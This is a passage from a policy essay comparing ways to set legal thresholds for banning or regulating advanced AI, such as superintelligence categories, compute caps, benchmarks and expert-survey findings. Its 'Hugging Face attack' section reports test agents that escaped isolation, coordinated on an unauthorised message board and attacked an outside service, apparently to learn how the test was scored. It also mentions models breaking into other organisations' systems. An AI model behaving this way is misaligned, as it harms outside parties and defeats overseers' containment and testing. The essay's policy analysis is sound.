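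Miotti's own enforcement plans rely on computing power. He wants governments to monitor data centres, which satellites can see, and the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States. The main provision of the treaty proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. He wants a ban because of superintelligence, but inspectors would mostly check chips and data centres. He warns that within a few years, building superintelligence might take so little computing power that nobody could monitor it.

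Miotti's argument also needs the premise that no safeguard would be good enough. Capability thresholds usually trigger better safeguards, which would be pointless for a system that nobody could control. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight and cites Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. That estimate is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. The disagreement probably depends mostly on this premise, because someone who expects control methods to improve would prefer a threshold that triggers safeguards to one that triggers a permanent ban.

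### The argument that nobody could apply it

Critics argue that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a system has crossed it. No agreed test exists for AGI or superintelligence, so they conclude that neither can be a threshold.

Sam Raus, a commentator writing for the conservative site Townhall, says there is no technical, scientific or legal definition of when a model becomes superintelligent. The reply to Miotti in Persuasion calls intelligence itself a subjective judgment, like beauty or virtue. It points out that a machine can pass the bar exam without being competent to practise law, since a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions.

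Raus overstates his point, because researchers and legislators have written many definitions, though they lack an agreed test. The reply in Persuasion also supports a conclusion its author doesn't want. It recommends that independent experts test and approve "at least the more powerful" AI systems, and they could hardly do so without some way to compare how powerful systems are.

The critics are right that no agreed test existed in late 2026, but a legislature could set one without waiting for researchers to agree. It could adopt the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, choose the tests and require a score of 90%. Regulators could then determine whether a model passed, though developers would contest the result and a model with no long-term memory could still pass. So the lack of an agreed test shows that "AGI" and "superintelligence" don't work as thresholds by themselves, not that a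 law could never make them work.

Vague terms can also settle clear cases. Bello writes that current systems have yet to reach superintelligence, and Aguirre gives no existing examples of it. A superintelligence threshold would mainly be hard to apply to future systems, while an AGI threshold would cause disputes immediately. Superintelligence is therefore the more workable term for now, but a ban would depend on it most when the evidence became disputed.

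### Errors that would survive a perfect test

Even a threshold based on a perfect test of generality would cover harmless general systems and miss dangerous narrow ones, because breadth and danger are different properties.

Supporters can reply that other rules should deal with narrow systems, just as separate laws already deal with explosives and poisons. That answers the complaint about misses but not the one about false alarms, which could block valuable uses of AI. The reply in Persuasion gives the example of AI that could help design a deadly virus but also help develop a vaccine against it, and a ban on the most capable general systems might prevent both.

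False alarms are a serious objection to banning AGI, since a system could match people at most tasks and remain under control. They are less of a problem for a ban on superintelligence as Miotti defines it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He describes swarms of fully autonomous systems that are powerful enough to outcompete humanity and that no human can control, and nothing that fits this description is harmless. But his definition is harder to apply, because a regulator would have to establish that a system was uncontrollable.

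Raus would avoid the problem by regulating what AI does instead of how intelligent it becomes. If a system commits fraud or hacks a network, he would enforce existing laws against fraud and hacking. This works reasonably well when a court can punish the people responsible and compensate the victims, but it is little help against a harm too large to compensate.

### Vague standards, effects and precursors

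Supporters of a category threshold can point out that the law already uses vague standards, such as "unfit to drive". But officers and courts apply that standard after seeing many impaired drivers, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. A vague standard seems fair when a regulator uses it to delay a release, but much less fair when a court uses it to send a developer to prison for up to 20 years, as the Sanders–Casar bill would allow.

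Another reply is to define the category by a system's effects, which avoids measuring intelligence. The test in the British bill is whether a system can defeat the authorities responsible for national security. Alex Sobel told parliament that the danger was a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize control of critical infrastructure, according to Pinsent Masons. But the most convincing evidence that nobody can control a system is a failure to control it, and by then it is too late for a rule to prevent that failure.

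The third approach lets an agency regulate precursors to superintelligence, which are easier to test for than superintelligence itself. Whether this works depends on how the law defines them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The magazine reports that it would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the six. The first characteristic listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

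The bill's sponsors say current models can already do this and can also hack into computers, which is another of the six characteristics, so the bill would ban existing frontier models. An agency could reduce these false alarms by setting a level for each characteristic, such as doubling the pace of research, but only if the statute allowed it. An open-ended phrase like "could lead to" also brings back the original difficulty, because officials would need to know what leads to superintelligence.

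The word "superintelligence" is becoming less useful. Bello argues that if every AI system counts as superintelligence, as it does under President Trump's executive order, the word can no longer mark the line at which more capable systems need closer checks. The US government has been pressing other governments to use the word the same way. In October 2026, the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee issued a statement that avoided both "AI" and "superintelligence" and referred to "advanced intelligence technologies".

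Legislators can still define superintelligence however they like in a statute. Confusion about the term is more harmful in public debate and in negotiations, where two governments could agree to control "superintelligence" and mean different things.

### What experts and the public told the Oxford survey

The best evidence on which thresholds experts want comes from a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts, and 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. The survey had 98 statements grouped under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds and what should happen when a system crosses one.

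Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so an average of 1 means "somewhat agree". The table gives averages for the four main kinds of threshold. In the survey, "red line" meant a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds.

| Kind of threshold | It should exist | A role for it | What a company should do after crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
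| Capability | 1.13 | Show when more safeguards are needed: 1.21 | Add safeguards: 1.23 |
| Risk | 1.07 | Inform decisions about release: 1.22 | Examine the system further before release: 1.49 |
| Red line | 1.01 | Show when to withdraw or shut down a released system: 1.07 | Pause development and deployment: 1.27 |
| Training compute | 0.28 | Select systems for closer examination: 0.68 | Assess the risks further: 0.97 |

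Participants disagreed most about the statement on whether to have compute thresholds. Private-sector participants averaged −0.17 on using compute to select systems for examination, while everyone else averaged 0.79. This comparison is rough because only about a fifth of participants who gave their sector worked in the private sector.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether AGI or superintelligence should be a threshold, so their survey can't show what the experts thought of using either as one. Participants did support red lines, which come closest to such a threshold because they can justify stopping development. But red lines concern particular capabilities. The paper's examples, taken from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, include an AI system copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, seeking power and deceiving regulators.

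Participants agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56, the highest average in the survey), which they cannot currently do with category thresholds. Participants strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08).

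A separate public consultation drew 45 participants, who answered six open questions. Most of those who discussed compute thresholds wanted other kinds of threshold as well. Nineteen participants suggested thresholds based on capability, 14 on the number of users or the setting in which people use a system, 13 on risk, and 11 on autonomy, which is one part of Aguirre's definition of AGI.

Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive, not authoritative. Their questions may have encouraged people to think that thresholds are desirable, and some participants complained that the survey focused on single models and neglected interactions between AI systems. Only one person in the consultation raised such interactions, and two years later a large group of interacting agents attacked Hugging Face.

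### Five hard cases

The table compares five cases with each kind of threshold. Covering the average-level assistant counts as a false alarm because it is harmless, and leaving out any of the other four counts as a miss because they are dangerous. The benchmark column uses a threshold of a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks.

| Case | General-purpose model (EU) | AGI or superintelligence | Compute above 10²⁵ | Eight-hour time horizon | Dangerous capability | Large developer |
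|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model trained with under 10²³ FLOP | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Caught if someone tests it | Miss if the developer is small |
| Assistant at average human level with no dangerous skill | False alarm | False alarm under some definitions of AGI | False alarm if training used enough compute | Probably exempt | Exempt | False alarm if the developer is large |
| Coding agent that speeds up AI research but fails simple visual puzzles | Probably caught | Usually a miss | Caught unless training was very efficient | Probably caught | Caught if the level is low enough | Caught if the developer is large |
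| Group of agents acting together | Covers the model, not the group | Miss | Covers the model, not the group | Covers the model, not the group | Caught if testers examine the group | Caught if the developer is large |
| Model used only inside its developer | Disputed | Depends on whether the rule covers development | Caught if the duty begins with training | Miss without access for testers | The developer may know, but outsiders may not | Caught if the developer is large |

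#### The biology model

The biology model is too narrow to count as general or superintelligent, and too small for every compute threshold, including the revoked American threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological data. METR's software tasks would not measure its danger. Only a test of what the model can do with pathogens would do that, and a regulator would first have to know that the model existed. A rule based on training data, such as the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses, might identify the model sooner.

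#### The average-level assistant

Aguirre would class the assistant as "weak" AGI, and it could meet Morris and colleagues' Competent level, depending on which people testers compared it with. He writes that such systems have entered society relatively smoothly and that most users treat them like a smart but limited temporary worker. The false alarm would mostly mean paperwork under the EU's AI Act. But the first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill described a ban on any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and the same mistake would make the assistant illegal under such a ban.

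This case is a little idealised, because the assistant, like an average person, could write a fraudulent letter. Aguirre also notes that AI systems can be copied and don't get tired. A million copies that somebody directs to commit fraud would do harm, even though one assistant with ordinary skills may be harmless.

#### The coding agent

The coding agent would lose points for visual processing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so it could never reach the 100% they require for AGI, and it would also fail Aguirre's definition. But a model can speed up research without replacing researchers. According to the Indian Express, METR found that human researchers remained in control at Anthropic, while much of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant.

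Capability thresholds can fail in a similar way if they are set at full automation. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger, partly because the argument did not account for the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before full automation. OpenAI's High level for AI research doesn't require full automation, so it might apply to the agent sooner.

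#### The Hugging Face attack

The attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but METR found in an investigation published on 26 August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

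METR accepts no payment for such investigations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to its *Featured Research*. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system had also gained access to four other public services, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports. Anthropic and Meta disclosed separate incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems.

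Most thresholds apply to a model, and training compute is the same whether the developer runs one copy or 1,200. Yet the number of copies can make a large difference. If one agent has a 1% chance of finding a way into a network, the chance that at least one of 700 independent agents succeeds is 99.9%. Copies of one model often fail in the same way, so the real advantage is probably smaller. But if the agents share what they find, one agent's success can help all the others.

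A category could be written to cover groups. Miotti's definition refers to swarms, and Aguirre suggests picturing superintelligence as many superhuman AGIs with excellent coordination. But the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face was far from outcompeting humanity, so a ban on superintelligence would not have covered it. Testing the agents together would have been more useful than testing them one at a time. Such a test would need strong isolation, because this attack began inside a test.

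#### The internal model

Three of the unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. These models accounted for much of the acceleration METR measured. A rule that applies only from release would not have covered them, and a benchmark score is no use to a regulator if the developer doesn't share the model.

Bello warns that the systems most likely to cross the superintelligence threshold are the ones outsiders can't see. She notes that China's draft rules of 2023 covered unreleased systems but the final version exempted them. The EU's position remains disputed. The Sanders–Casar bill is clearer. Reason reports that it covers both internal and external deployment, so deployment inside a company would be illegal, but enforcing the ban would still require someone to detect the violation.

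A rule based on developer size easily covers the internal model, along with any other large company's AI, regardless of what the AI can do. It is therefore better suited to reporting duties than to a ban.

### Combining the thresholds

Some of these errors cancel out when a rule combines thresholds. One common design uses compute to select which models to examine, tests to determine which safeguards they need, and a category to define what the rule is meant to prevent.

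The order of the first two steps affects which errors remain. Suppose the compute threshold catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones, tests have the same error rates, and the two make mistakes independently.

| When the rule applies | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and tests are both positive | 64% | 1% |
| Either one is positive | 96% | 19% |

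Requiring both results prevents most false alarms but misses over a third of the dangerous models. Accepting either result misses few of them, but the regulator would have to test every model. A sensible compromise would require registration above the compute threshold, let officials test suspicious models below it, and ban only models with worrying test results.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes close to this design. Its testing programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisTrack. But models would not have to pass the tests, so the bill lacks the design's middle step.

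MIRI's researchers rely more heavily on compute. They believe that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that better methods could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist. The agreement's stated aim is useful when methods improve, because officials who know that the compute limit exists to prevent superintelligence have a reason to lower the limit as developers learn to do more with less compute.

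A restriction on a category of AI can also include a condition for ending it. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, supports a pause until there is strong public support and scientists agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. A pause is less rigid than a permanent ban, but this one adds another vague threshold, since somebody has to decide when scientists agree. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers have asked Andy Burnham to back Sobel's ban, and that the government has replied that the ban is not the right approach.

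Miotti would object to a combined rule that only slowed development, because he thinks slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. ControlAI has shown Congress a draft bill that would ban superintelligence and let other AI work continue. Doing both depends heavily on a definition of superintelligence that officials can apply. A compute limit would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop some of the work Miotti wants to allow.

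Representative Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would replace the broad category with one capability, recursive self-improvement. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. A narrow bill may therefore get more attention than the original did. But Reason notes that the existing bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. Casar would have to decide whether the term covers researchers who work twice as fast with an AI assistant, or only a system that builds its successor without them.

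A combined rule with these powers would do better on most of the five cases than any single threshold. The assistant might exceed the compute threshold, but tests would clear it. The rule would catch the coding agent only if it set a capability threshold below full automation, and it would cover the internal model only if its duties began when training did. Testers would have to run agents in groups to catch another case like the Hugging Face one. The biology model would remain the hardest to find, because even officials with the power to test small models can't test one they have never heard of.
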